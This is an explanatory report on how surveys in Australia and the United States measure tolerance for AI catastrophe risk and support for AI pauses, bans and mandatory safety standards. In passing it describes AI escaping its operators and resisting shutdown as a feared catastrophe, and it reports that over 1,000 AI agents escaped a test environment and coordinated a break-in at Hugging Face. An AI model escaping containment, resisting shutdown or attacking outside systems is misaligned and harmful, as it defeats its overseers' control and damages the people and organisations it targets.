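# Public Intolerance of AI Catastrophe Risk and Support for Pauses and Regulation

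## What the surveys ask and how their answers can be compared

Pollsters who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) ask people how much risk they would accept and what governments and companies should do about it. The two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reported that about half of 933 Australians would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 21 percent chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's over mandatory safety standards, but 63 percent chose the ban over no regulation.

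An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI kills a large share of humanity or permanently ends human control. People fear, for example, that AI could help someone build a biological weapon, or could escape its operators and resist shutdown. Noetel cites forecasters with good track records who put the risk at 2 to 12 percent by 2100, and AI researchers and company heads who put it at 2 to 25 percent. By autumn 2026, the subject had become part of ordinary politics. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, while President Donald Trump resisted one because he was concerned that China would gain an advantage.

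Universities, news organizations, research centers and campaign groups all now poll the public on these matters. They seldom use the same question.

### The kinds of question

The most direct way to measure tolerance is to ask people whether a specific probability is acceptable. The answer gives a person's stated risk tolerance, which is the highest probability of catastrophe, or the loosest safety standard, they say is acceptable. The Australian question offered large benefits in return for the risk, so refusing that risk is stronger evidence of low tolerance than refusing one that brings no benefit.

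Few people have practice judging whether a 1 percent risk is high, so a pollster may offer a familiar safety standard instead. In the Australian survey, 94 percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Respondents can answer that question without arithmetic, but it compares different kinds of risk. Airline safety is measured as the risk of death per flight, about 1 in 30 million by Noetel's figure, while a forecast of catastrophe covers all of humanity over decades.

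People answering questions about worry don't give a probability. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000 might be very concerned, given the stakes, and so might someone who puts it at 1 in 2.

Perceived probability is how likely someone thinks the catastrophe is. It is easy to confuse with tolerance because both are given as percentages. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely they thought it was that progress in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. The 1,321 who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high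 figures, so "the average estimate" could refer to either number. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the question for the audience of an event at Harvard, whose mean estimate before the event was 50.5 percent. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience being self-selected, and also to changes in wording, the use of answer ranges instead of free numerical answers, and more than two years of progress in AI between the surveys.

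Pollsters also ask about the pace of AI development. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent for February. More people thought the pace was about right in the AP-NORC poll (27 percent) than in the Pew poll (19 percent), where another 16 percent were not sure. These answers don't show which policies people prefer, because someone who finds the pace too fast may want a new law or a pause, or may dislike the change without wanting anything done.

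Policy questions come in two formats. A single-proposal question asks whether respondents support or oppose one measure, without offering an alternative. The polling firm Data for Progress used this format in September 2026 for a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just announced. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68 percent of more than 1,300 likely voters supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it. In a forced choice, respondents must pick one of two or more options, as in the AI Policy Institute's question about standards and a ban. Single-proposal questions show whether people find a measure acceptable, while forced choices show whether they prefer it to something else. Someone can therefore support a pause in one poll and choose standards over a pause in another without contradicting themselves.

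### A scale of policies

From mildest to strictest, the measures that appear in these polls are roughly these:

- Voluntary review: developers may submit a system for government checks before release, and those that decline face no penalty.
- Mandatory standards: the law sets safety requirements, and development continues as long as developers meet them.
- Licensing: a developer needs official permission before it builds or releases a system, much as a drug company does before it sells a new medicine.
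- Slowdown: development goes on, but at a lower speed. Pollsters often leave open how anyone would bring this about.
- Pause: developers temporarily stop building systems more capable than today's, usually until someone can show that a safety condition holds.
- Permanent ban: the law prohibits some class of AI with no date or condition for lifting the prohibition. The usual candidate is superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human cognition.

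The order is only approximate, because the measures also differ in what they cover. A permanent ban on superintelligence could leave every current product untouched, while a pause on anything more capable than today's models would stop next year's releases. A pause is also effectively a ban if no developer can ever meet its safety condition.

Pollsters' labels often do not match this scale. The "outright ban" in the AI Policy Institute's poll would have lasted only until research proved the systems safe, so it was a pause. The Sanders–Casar proposal combined a pause on advanced AI with a permanent ban on superintelligence, and Data for Progress asked about both in one question. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* advises against such "double-barreled" questions because the results are hard to interpret. Some of the 68 percent who supported the proposal may have wanted only the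 pause or only the ban.

The term "regulation" is even less precise. In a Gallup survey, 97 percent of Americans said AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but 54 percent thought the US government should write rules for AI companies, and 53 percent thought companies should work together on a shared set of their own. The 97 percent therefore includes supporters of federal licensing as well as supporters of an industry code.

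Adding support for "regulation" to support for "a pause" does not give the share of the public that wants limits. The sum can count people twice. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found nearly three-quarters of US adults in favor of slow, heavily regulated development and just under two-thirds in favor of an immediate pause until developers prove safety. If the whole sample answered both questions, more than a third must have said yes to both. The two policies can also be competing answers to one question. In a forced choice between standards and a pause, each person who picks standards counts for regulation and against the pause. Slowing down and stopping compete in the same way. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 47 percent chose to slow down and 30 percent chose to stop until someone can evaluate safety. CBS News' *Will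 AI harm humans?*, on another September 2026 poll, reports in its headline that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

If a person rejects a 1 percent risk of AI catastrophe but prefers standards to a pause, their policy preference doesn't match their stated risk tolerance. A pollster could measure both opinions in one interview.

How much a policy preference affects a person's vote depends on salience, which is how much the issue matters to them compared with other issues. A voter may want strict AI laws and still choose a candidate based on the price of groceries. Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, reported for Fox News that 77 percent of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. This doesn't show how they rank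 AI against other issues, since a voter can call ten issues urgent. Rankings, in turn, can depend on the question format. When Pew asked after the 2008 presidential election which one issue had mattered most to people's vote, 58 percent chose the economy from a list, but only 35 percent named it when answering in their own words. In an AP-NORC poll, 39 percent said they trusted neither party to handle AI well, so even a voter who puts AI first may not know whom to reward.

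Public preferences may also differ from the law. About 8 in 10 US adults in the AP-NORC poll called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while the president opposed slowing development. In Australia, 74 percent of Noetel's respondents worried that the government would regulate AI too little, while the Productivity Commission, which advises that government on economic policy, argued that AI-specific regulation should be a "last resort". Other places have gone further, and Noetel cites the European Union's AI-specific rules of 2024 and California's regulation of the most advanced models. Lawmakers pass over popular proposals for many reasons, including lack of time and organized opposition, so the absence of a law is weak evidence that people do not want one.

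### Some polling terms

Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. An acquiescent respondent might agree that AI developers should pause and, later in the same survey, that they should press ahead. Pew's guide notes that less educated and less informed people do this more, and recommends asking respondents to choose between alternative statements instead. The agree-or-disagree format is still common. *Acquiescence bias inflates estimates of conspiratorial beliefs and political misperceptions* reports a review of 60 published articles on false beliefs, 28 of which relied on survey questions that presented people with a conspiratorial or false statement.

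A forced choice between policies prevents respondents from simply agreeing with a statement, but its result depends on the alternative offered. In an AI Policy Institute poll, voters preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22 percent, but this result alone doesn't show how many would have preferred something stricter than either.

Polls also differ in how they recruit respondents. Members of a probability-based panel are selected at random. Pew Research Center recruits its panel from a random sample of home addresses, so nearly every US adult has some chance of being invited. AP-NORC's poll also used a probability-based panel. Pew's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* explains that opt-in panels consist of volunteers who join through banner ads, social media and similar sources. These volunteers earn rewards for finishing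 surveys, and some rush through without reading the questions. In one Pew experiment, which the Pittsburgh television station WPXI also reported, 12 percent of opt-in respondents under 30 claimed to have a license to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero.

Bogus answers most distort estimates of rare opinions. If 5 percent of a sample answers a yes-or-no question at random, an 80 percent majority shrinks by only a point or two, but an opinion nobody holds can appear to have 2 or 3 percent support. Estimates for young and Hispanic people need extra care because bogus respondents disproportionately claim to belong to those groups. In a 2023 study, Pew Research Center found errors for those groups nearly twice as large as for the population as a whole. The AI Policy Institute bought its sample through Cint, an online marketplace for panels. The pollster Langer (2026)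 complained in *Opt-in Online Research* that such marketplaces list hundreds of panels without showing how they were created or are managed.

The margin of error measures how far a result may be off simply because the pollster surveyed a sample rather than everyone. AP-NORC's margin is 2.9 points, so its 64 percent represents a range of about 61 to 67 percent. In the same poll, 23 percent trust Democrats more on AI and 21 percent trust Republicans more, a difference too small to count as a lead. The calculation assumes random selection, but the AI Policy Institute published a margin of 4.2 points for its opt-in sample. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, in a passage Langer quotes, calls this practice misleading.

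A survey's margin of error does not include the effect of question wording, which can be much larger. In January 2003, 68 percent of Americans told Pew that they favored military action in Iraq. When the question mentioned that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43 percent favored it.

### From intolerance to support for a halt

Calling a 1 percent risk of catastrophe unacceptable implies support for a pause only if the respondent also thinks the risk is higher than they would tolerate, thinks a pause would lower it, and accepts the drawbacks of pausing.

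Any of these conditions can fail. A man who refuses a 1 percent risk but believes the true figure is one in a billion can consistently support continued development. A woman who puts the risk at 20 percent may oppose an American pause because she expects Chinese developers to continue. Others will accept that the risk is too high and that a pause would reduce it, but still object to delayed medicines or slower growth. If mandatory standards would bring the risk below the tolerated level with smaller losses, a person has good reason to prefer them to a pause. Pollsters can quantify these conditions only if they ask the same people what risk they would tolerate, what risk they perceive and what risk they would expect after a halt.

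Support for a halt also doesn't imply concern about human extinction, because people could support one out of worry about jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own.

Four explanations could account for the mismatch, and more than one may be true. The simplest is that people mean what they say about risk and would accept long delays to reduce it, provided that the question includes what the delay would achieve. Another is that they want safeguards and a slower pace but think the danger doesn't justify a halt. AI catastrophe may also rank low among their political priorities, so that strong answers in a survey have little effect on how they vote. Or they may want limits but doubt that anyone could enforce them, particularly on a foreign rival.

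## The view that the public would accept long delays

People who refuse a small risk of AI catastrophe may mean it, and may want governments to act accordingly. The best evidence comes from the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which University of Queensland researchers ran in 2024 and 2025. In the 2025 survey, which Noetel drew on, 80 percent of Australians would support delaying advanced AI by 10 years if the delay cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. A majority would support even a 50-year delay. If those answers are sincere, the public's views on risk are consistent with the policies it wants, and the disagreement is between the public and its governments.

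### What Australians would give up

In the delay question, waiting 10 years cuts the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. That 4.5-point reduction means the delay has about a 1-in-22 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Four in five people thought that was worth the wait. Noetel gives no exact figure for the 50-year delay, but any majority for a delay that long is surprising, because many of the people who agreed to it would not live to use the technology. Presumably they were thinking of later generations, or they expect little from advanced AI.

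About half of the respondents refused a 1 percent risk in exchange for a stable climate and 20 more years of life. Judged only by a person's own lifespan, this is a bad decision. Someone with 40 years left who accepted a 1 percent chance of death would lose 0.4 years on average and gain almost 20. People who refuse must have other reasons, such as concern for their children's lives or the survival of humanity. Some may not believe the promise, or may think it wrong to gamble with other people's lives at any odds.

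In the same answers, up to half of the sample would take the risk if the benefits were large enough. With 933 respondents, sampling error alone is about 3 points either way, so it is unclear whether most Australians would refuse the 1 percent risk. But sampling error can't account for the 80 percent support for a 10-year delay.

The University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026) cites a technical report of November 2025 as the source of these figures. The researchers described their earlier methods in *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a briefing on the 2024 survey. They questioned 1,141 adults from a commercial online panel, with quotas for age, gender and state, and used census data to adjust the results to the whole population. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund paid for that survey. Many people in the effective altruism movement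 regard AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems, so the funder had an interest in the subject, but the results agree with those of pollsters without such an interest.

When the 2024 respondents chose three AI priorities for their government, they most often picked preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes. In an online discussion of the briefing, one of the researchers wondered whether people would have answered differently if the survey had told them what they would lose under each policy. The 2025 questions partly resolve this because they did specify a loss, which was years of waiting in one case and a longer life and a stable climate in the other.

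The researcher also doubted that most people can judge probabilities between 0.001 and 10 percent, a range that includes all the risks in the 2025 trade-offs. Respondents may have taken "from 5 percent to 0.5 percent" to mean "from worrying to small", and they might have agreed just as readily to a 10-year delay that cut the risk to 4 percent. A pollster could test this by giving different numbers to randomly chosen groups. If support barely changed, the 80 percent would show that people want AI to be safer, but not how much safer it would have to be for them to accept a 10-year delay.

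A bigger problem with the delay question is that people who don't want advanced AI lose nothing by waiting. In a 2026 poll by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, 64 percent of Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits, up 12 points from 2024, while 34 percent thought the benefits were greater. Many of the 64 percent might welcome a 10-year delay even if it did nothing for safety.

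They can't account for the whole result, though. Even if everyone outside the 34 percent backed the delay, that would make only 66 percent. The remaining 14 points would have to come from people who think AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so at least two in five of them would be willing to wait. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys, but it suggests that the delay also appeals to people who would lose something by it.

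### The aviation comparison

Noetel's best-known figure is that AI is "4,000 times riskier" than the standard Australians expect. Of those Australians, 94 percent expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The figure compares expected deaths per year. Expected deaths are the number of people an event would kill multiplied by its probability, so a 1 percent chance of 1,000 deaths counts as 10.

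Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year. Four thousand times that is 600,000, about as many as would die in Noetel's example of five Dreamliners crashing every day, if each carried about 330 people. He adds that the ratio is 30,000 by AI experts' own estimates. The table below extends these figures to 2100, assuming that is 75 years away and the world's population is 8 billion.

| | Expected deaths per year | Expected deaths by 2100 | Share of humanity |
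|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | 150 | 11,250 | 0.00014% |
| AI at 4,000 times the aviation figure | 600,000 | 45 million | 0.56% |
| AI at 30,000 times the aviation figure | 4.5 million | 338 million | 4.2% |

The forecasters' lowest estimate is a 2 percent chance of catastrophe by 2100. If a catastrophe killed everyone, that would mean 160 million expected deaths, or about 14,000 times the aviation figure. If it killed a tenth of humanity, the ratio would be about 1,400. At the same 2 percent probability, the ratio would be 4,000 if the average catastrophe killed about 28 percent of the world's people. The ratio therefore depends as much on a catastrophe's death toll as on its probability, and respondents had no reason to have a particular toll in mind.

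The image of daily crashes can also mislead, because airline deaths happen every year, while a 2 percent risk of catastrophe means a 98 percent chance that none of those 45 million deaths occur. The 45 million figure is an average, which is useful for comparing dangers, but many people would consider one event that ends civilization worse than the same number of deaths spread over decades. For them, the average understates the difference between AI and flying.

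Comparing a 2 percent risk by 2100 with aviation's risk of 1 in 30 million per flight requires an assumption about how often people fly. Among 8 billion people, 600,000 deaths a year is an annual risk of about 1 in 13,000 per person. That is around 2,250 times the risk to someone who takes one flight a year, but 225 times the risk to someone who takes ten.

Even the lowest of these ratios is far above the standard that respondents endorsed, so the choice of units doesn't affect whether AI meets it. That depends on whether the forecasts are roughly right. Unlike the aviation figure, which is a count of deaths, the AI figure is a judgment about something that has never happened. If the true risk were several thousand times lower than the forecasters think, AI would already be as safe as flying.

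It is also doubtful that 94 percent of people had such a strict standard in mind. Taken literally, 150 expected deaths a year would allow only about a 1-in-700,000 chance of human extinction by 2100. The 0.5 percent risk that remains after the delay in the other question is about 3,500 times higher. The two answers are compatible, because supporting the delay doesn't mean accepting the remaining risk. But most people know that flying is very safe and that authorities investigate every crash, and they may simply have wanted the same for AI. Some may have been thinking of chatbots or self-driving cars rather than catastrophe.

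### American polls on a pause

Pollsters have asked Americans directly about a pause, without giving any figures for risk. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports a survey of 1,509 adults conducted in July and August 2025. Sixty-seven percent favored a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place, while 16 percent opposed it and 17 percent were not sure.

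Supporters also felt more strongly than opponents. Some 36 percent strongly favored the pause and 5 percent strongly opposed it. Even if everyone who was unsure had opposed it, supporters would still have outnumbered opponents by two to one. The question began with "Some experts have proposed" and didn't mention that other experts disagree, which may have encouraged people to agree.

The poll on the Sanders–Casar bill produced almost the same level of support a year later. That proposal goes much further than the one in Verasight's question. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, it would do the following:

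- Permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence.
- Pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models.
- Create a cabinet-level agency to monitor the most advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.
- Punish violations with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.
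- Commit the United States to seeking international agreements, and to using measures such as export controls, to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world.

In addition to the pause and the ban, the bill would require developers to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems once the pause ended, Cappelletti (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. The bill's sponsors argue that it holds companies to their own promises: Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each said they would stop or delay development if their systems became too dangerous for their safeguards.

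How much the bill would prohibit depends on its definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so, as well as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The word "match" makes this definition much broader than the usual idea of a machine far beyond human ability. Axios reported in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) that OpenAI released a new model, Astra, on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president said it might qualify as artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. A regulator that agreed with him could conclude that the permanent ban already covered a product on sale.

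Voters in the Data for Progress poll are unlikely to have considered this, because they had only a description of the proposal to judge. The sponsors announced it on September 3, 2026, without releasing its full text. Common Dreams reported the poll the following week, and the lawmakers unveiled the bill on September 23. The poll found 68 percent in favor and 25 percent against, with support from 72 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and third-party voters, and 63 percent of Republicans.

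The poll came after a summer of alarming news. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had escaped their test environment and coordinated a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, and researchers at leading companies were warning publicly that AI could kill everyone. Some of the support could have been a reaction to these events. But Verasight had found 67 percent support for a pause a year before them, and the Future of Life Institute's survey of October 2025 found 64 percent, so majority support for a pause doesn't depend on such news. Opposition was 9 points higher in the 2026 poll than in Verasight's, and fewer people were undecided, but the two polls' questions and samples are too different to show whether anyone had changed their mind.

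Neither American poll measured willingness to wait for decades. The pause in Verasight's poll would end when stronger regulations were in place, and the bill's pause would end when the new agency had rules and a review process. A respondent might have expected either pause to last a year. The ban on superintelligence has no end date, but someone can support it without giving up the AI products they expect to use.

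### The distance between voters and governments

If the public would accept delays, governments have done much less than people want. In the 2025 SARA survey, 72 percent of Australians wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, and 83 percent thought regulation lagged behind the technology. Only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so leaving safety to the companies would not satisfy most people.

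This demand dates back to at least early 2024, when nine in ten Australians told researchers that a national government body should regulate AI, much as the Therapeutic Goods Administration regulates medicines. *Australians are concerned about AI risks* reports that the government was then planning mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses of AI and for the most advanced models. The Centre for Future Work's *Government light touch regulation* (2026) notes that the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 contained no new regulation.

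Andrew Charlton, a minister in the federal industry portfolio, has defended the government's approach, which he described as acting "when we see real risks", with each agency responsible for AI in its own field. He cited action on privacy and a ban on apps that make fake nude images. This approach works for harms that start small, because the government can respond before they spread. It is less suited to a catastrophe, which might come with little warning and leave no chance to legislate afterward. Charlton's critics and defenders disagree mainly about whether forecasts count as evidence of a "real risk".

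American politicians have been cautious as well. Congress had done little to restrain the industry by September 2026, and Cappelletti wrote that the Sanders–Casar bill faced "long odds" because the Republican majority had struggled to agree even on milder rules. Most Republican voters in the Data for Progress poll supported the proposal, but the Republican president resisted greater oversight. In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that potential Democratic presidential candidates were avoiding the subject of Sanders's proposed pause.

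Politicians can change their positions quickly. When Sanders called for a moratorium on new data centers in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates from across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses on data centers. This precedent is only partly relevant, because people may object to a data center near their homes without fearing a catastrophe. A few candidates have connected data centers to catastrophe risk. William Lawrence, the Democratic nominee for a House seat in Michigan, said that even a 5 percent chance of disasters such as an AI-enabled bioweapon was too great, and called for a pause on both AI models and data center construction.

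Governments that have passed no AI safety rules are behind public opinion, whether or not people would also accept a long halt. Noetel uses the Australians' willingness to wait to argue for mandatory safety testing, independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and nine in ten respondents said such safeguards would increase their trust in AI. He does not propose a 10-year halt. In a Gallup survey, 80 percent of U.S. adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The figure comes from *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list of polls from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favors strict regulation.

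### What the delay question leaves out

The 80 percent result depends on respondents having been told that a 10-year delay would cut the risk to a tenth of its starting level. No government could promise that, because nobody knows what a delay would achieve. An Australian government also could not bring one about alone, since the most capable systems come from the United States and China. The question did not mention rival countries that might continue, how the delay would be enforced, or lost income. If advanced AI would have added 1 percentage point to economic growth each year, people would be about 10 percent better off after 10 years without the delay, and some supporters might change their minds if they were told this.

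Leaving out the complications is, however, the right method if a pollster wants to know what people value. Suppose the question had mentioned China and support had fallen to 50 percent. The people who withdrew their support might care less about catastrophe than about winning a race, or they might care a great deal about catastrophe but think China would make the delay useless. Their answers would look the same. By specifying what the delay would achieve, the researchers could measure how people weigh safety against speed, separately from whether they think a delay would work. Similarly, a doctor might ask a patient whether a 90 percent chance of a cure would be worth three months of pain before discussing whether a particular treatment offers that chance.

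That makes the question a good measure of values but a poor predictor of support for any actual policy. For example, a woman might accept a 10-year delay for the full 4.5-point reduction in risk, but not for less than 2 points. If she thinks the delay is useless unless other countries join, and that the chance of that is only one in three, she expects an average reduction of 1.5 points and would oppose the delay. A majority that supports an ideal delay could shrink in this way without anyone becoming more tolerant of catastrophe.

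The starting risk of 5 percent is also an assumption, and many Australians may not share it. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message survey of 3,543 people, found that 25 percent believed AI posed a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20 percent in 2023. In the 2024 SARA survey, about one in three thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. Some of the people who dismissed extinction may still expect a lesser catastrophe. Those who see no serious danger could still answer the delay question as a hypothetical, but they would have little reason to support a delay in practice.

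The American polls avoid this problem because respondents had to rely on their own beliefs about the danger and about whether a pause would help. About two-thirds still supported a pause, which is evidence that support for a temporary halt doesn't require a guarantee of success. But these polls mentioned no costs and offered no other policy, and a halt gets much less support in polls that offer mandatory standards as an alternative. The evidence of support for waiting as long as 50 years comes only from the Australian survey, where the delay came with a guaranteed benefit.

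## The view that people want safeguards and a slower pace, not a halt

When pollsters offer safety rules as an alternative to a halt, most people choose the rules. This suggests a consistent but moderate public that won't accept companies building dangerous AI without oversight, but wants that oversight to make AI safe, not to stop it. The aviation standard that 94 percent of Australians endorsed fits this reading, because governments made flying safe by regulating it rather than grounding planes.

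### Three policies, two at a time

The best evidence for this view comes from the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely US voters in June 2026. The researchers described three policies and had voters choose between them in pairs. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording:

- No regulation: companies that make AI face no additional rules, and users bear all responsibility for illegal activity.
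- Regulatory guardrails: the law requires companies to implement safety and security measures for their most advanced models. Models must have guardrails against extreme risks, which include people using AI to create bioweapons and AI evading human control.
- Ban: the law forbids building systems more powerful than existing ones "for the time being". Companies may build them only after more research has proved that they would be safe.

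The guardrails are mandatory standards, and the ban, being temporary, is a pause.

| Pairing | First policy | Second policy | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 19% |

Far more people chose standards than no regulation, but few politicians would defend the no-regulation option, which exempted AI makers from all new rules and left users with the blame. Only 7 percent of Democrats and 9 percent of Republicans chose it.

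The choice between standards and a ban is more informative because both policies restrict developers. Standards won by 45 points, with 64 percent of Democrats and 69 percent of Republicans choosing them. The ban was temporary, so a dislike of permanent prohibitions can't explain why only 21 percent chose it. Because the option began with the word "ban", it may have put off some people who would have accepted the same policy if it were called a "pause".

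When standards were not an option, the ban became the majority choice in both parties, with support from 73 percent of Democrats and 56 percent of Republicans. The AI Policy Institute interprets this as "a refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition". The numbers support that interpretation. If the whole sample answered both questions, at least two-thirds of the people who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards.

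Together, the pairings rank standards first, a temporary ban second and no regulation last. Pairwise votes don't always produce a consistent ranking, because majorities can prefer one policy to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. These votes formed no such cycle, which suggests that most voters saw the three policies as points on a scale and wanted something in the middle.

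The institute's report describes its central questions as having "the counterargument attached", but in the three pairings above, voters saw no arguments against the policies, such as that standards or a ban might slow innovation or help China. Other questions in the survey did include objections. After reading that mandatory safety tests before release could slow innovation and give the government too much control, 71 percent still supported a bill to require them and 13 percent opposed it. In a similar question, 65 percent supported a formal review process. Most respondents therefore supported safeguards even after reading objections, but the survey did not test the ban this way.

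If respondents saw the questions in the published order, they had read repeatedly about cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of control before they reached the pairings. That could have made the option of no regulation look worse. It seems less likely to have turned them against the ban, which the same dangers would appear to justify.

### How one survey produced both 82 percent and 21 percent

Earlier in the questionnaire, 82 percent of the same voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it, and 8 percent disagreed. This condition sounds much like the ban, since both would make developers wait for evidence of safety, but only 21 percent chose the ban over standards.

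Most of the difference comes from the alternative people were offered. The ban was described the same way in both pairings, but 63 percent chose it over no regulation and 21 percent chose it over standards. That 42-point drop accounts for about two-thirds of the 61-point gap between 82 and 21 percent. The other 19 points must come from the format and wording of the questions. The split is approximate because some people preferred even "no regulation" to the ban, while the statement about smarter-than-human AI had no alternative.

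The format probably raised agreement with the statement, and acquiescence may be part of the reason. The statement was also unusually hard to reject, since disagreeing would seem to mean that companies should build machines they can't control. It described what companies "should not" do but didn't mention a law, and a voter could think building such a machine is reckless without wanting to make it illegal.

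The two questions also set different limits. Many people would think of AI smarter than humans as something for the future, but a ban on anything "more powerful than those currently in existence" would apply to the next model each company planned to release. The institute cites research that found the length of tasks AI can complete on its own has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, so a freeze at the current level would have had effects almost immediately. An accountant who relies on an AI assistant and looks forward to a better one could agree with the statement and reject the ban.

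The conditions for resuming differ too. In the statement, a company must demonstrate control of its system, whereas under the ban, research must "prove" that more powerful systems would be safe. Some voters may have taken this to mean the ban would never end.

Finally, the standards option required guardrails to prevent AI from evading human control, which was the danger in the statement. A voter who wanted control first could therefore choose standards and expect to get it without stopping development. At least 48 percent of the sample must have agreed with the statement and then chosen standards over the ban, assuming everyone answered both questions. Those answers are consistent if the respondents believed the guardrails would work.

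The survey gave respondents no reason to doubt that the standards would work. In the Australian delay question, the researchers likewise stipulated that waiting would reduce the risk. In both cases, respondents favored a policy after being told what it would achieve. A pollster could find out how much the promise matters by telling a random half of the sample that experts disagree about whether such guardrails are possible. If many of those voters switched to the ban, that would show they had chosen standards mainly because they expected them to work.

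### Data centers and other things people would ban

The institute ran a similar test on data centers. When the choice was between banning new data centers from their community and allowing them with no AI-specific rules, 57 percent of voters chose the ban. When the data centers' AI systems would be subject to guardrails, 38 percent chose the ban and 47 percent preferred to let the data centers in. Support for the ban fell by 19 points among Democrats and 20 among Republicans.

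The institute also reports that large majorities of Democrats (72 percent) and Republicans (76 percent) "accept" a data center with guardrails. Those figures come from a question that offered only regulated or unregulated data centers, so voters could avoid choosing one only by answering "not sure". When voters could refuse a data center, 54 percent of Republicans chose the regulated one, while Democrats split evenly, with 44 percent choosing it and 44 percent refusing.

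Guardrails on AI changed many minds, which is puzzling because they would do little about the usual complaints about data centers. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 65 percent of Americans opposed an AI data center in their community and 24 percent supported one. Given three possible reasons, 72 percent of the opponents cited electricity costs, 64 percent water use and 41 percent noise. The guardrails in the institute's question included measures on safety, security, transparency and help for workers, but none on electricity or water.

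The voters who changed their answer may have objected to AI itself until the guardrails reassured them. Or they may have chosen what sounded like a reasonable compromise without considering what the guardrails would do. If so, some of the 66 percent who chose standards over a ban on more powerful AI probably did so for the same reason. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but the second is a reason not to treat the 66 percent result as informed support for a particular set of rules.

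The data center results show that people don't automatically choose the milder policy. When guardrails were also an option, the local ban kept two-thirds of its support, while the ban on more powerful AI kept only one-third. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 38 percent wanted the federal government to ban AI-generated images and audio from political ads, 45 percent wanted it to require disclosure, and 11 percent wanted no regulation. Many Americans are willing to prohibit a use of AI they dislike even when they could choose a rule instead, so a general reluctance to ban things can't fully explain the low support for halting AI development.

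### Slowing down is more popular than stopping

In the September 2026 Quinnipiac University Poll of 1,202 adults, 47 percent thought US companies should slow down, and 30 percent wanted them to stop until safety can be evaluated. The remaining 23 percent chose one of the other two positions on pace or gave no opinion. Offering four positions allowed for views in between, which a choice between two policies can hide.

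The pause in this question had an easier condition than the AI Policy Institute's ban, because evaluating a system's safety is easier than proving it. That may be why the pause drew 9 points more support than the ban did when standards were the alternative. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened between the two polls, may also have made people more willing to support a stop.

Even after that summer, far more people were worried about AI than wanted a halt. Thirty-eight percent were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 percent were somewhat concerned. Fewer people wanted a halt than were very concerned, so at least some of the very concerned preferred a milder course.

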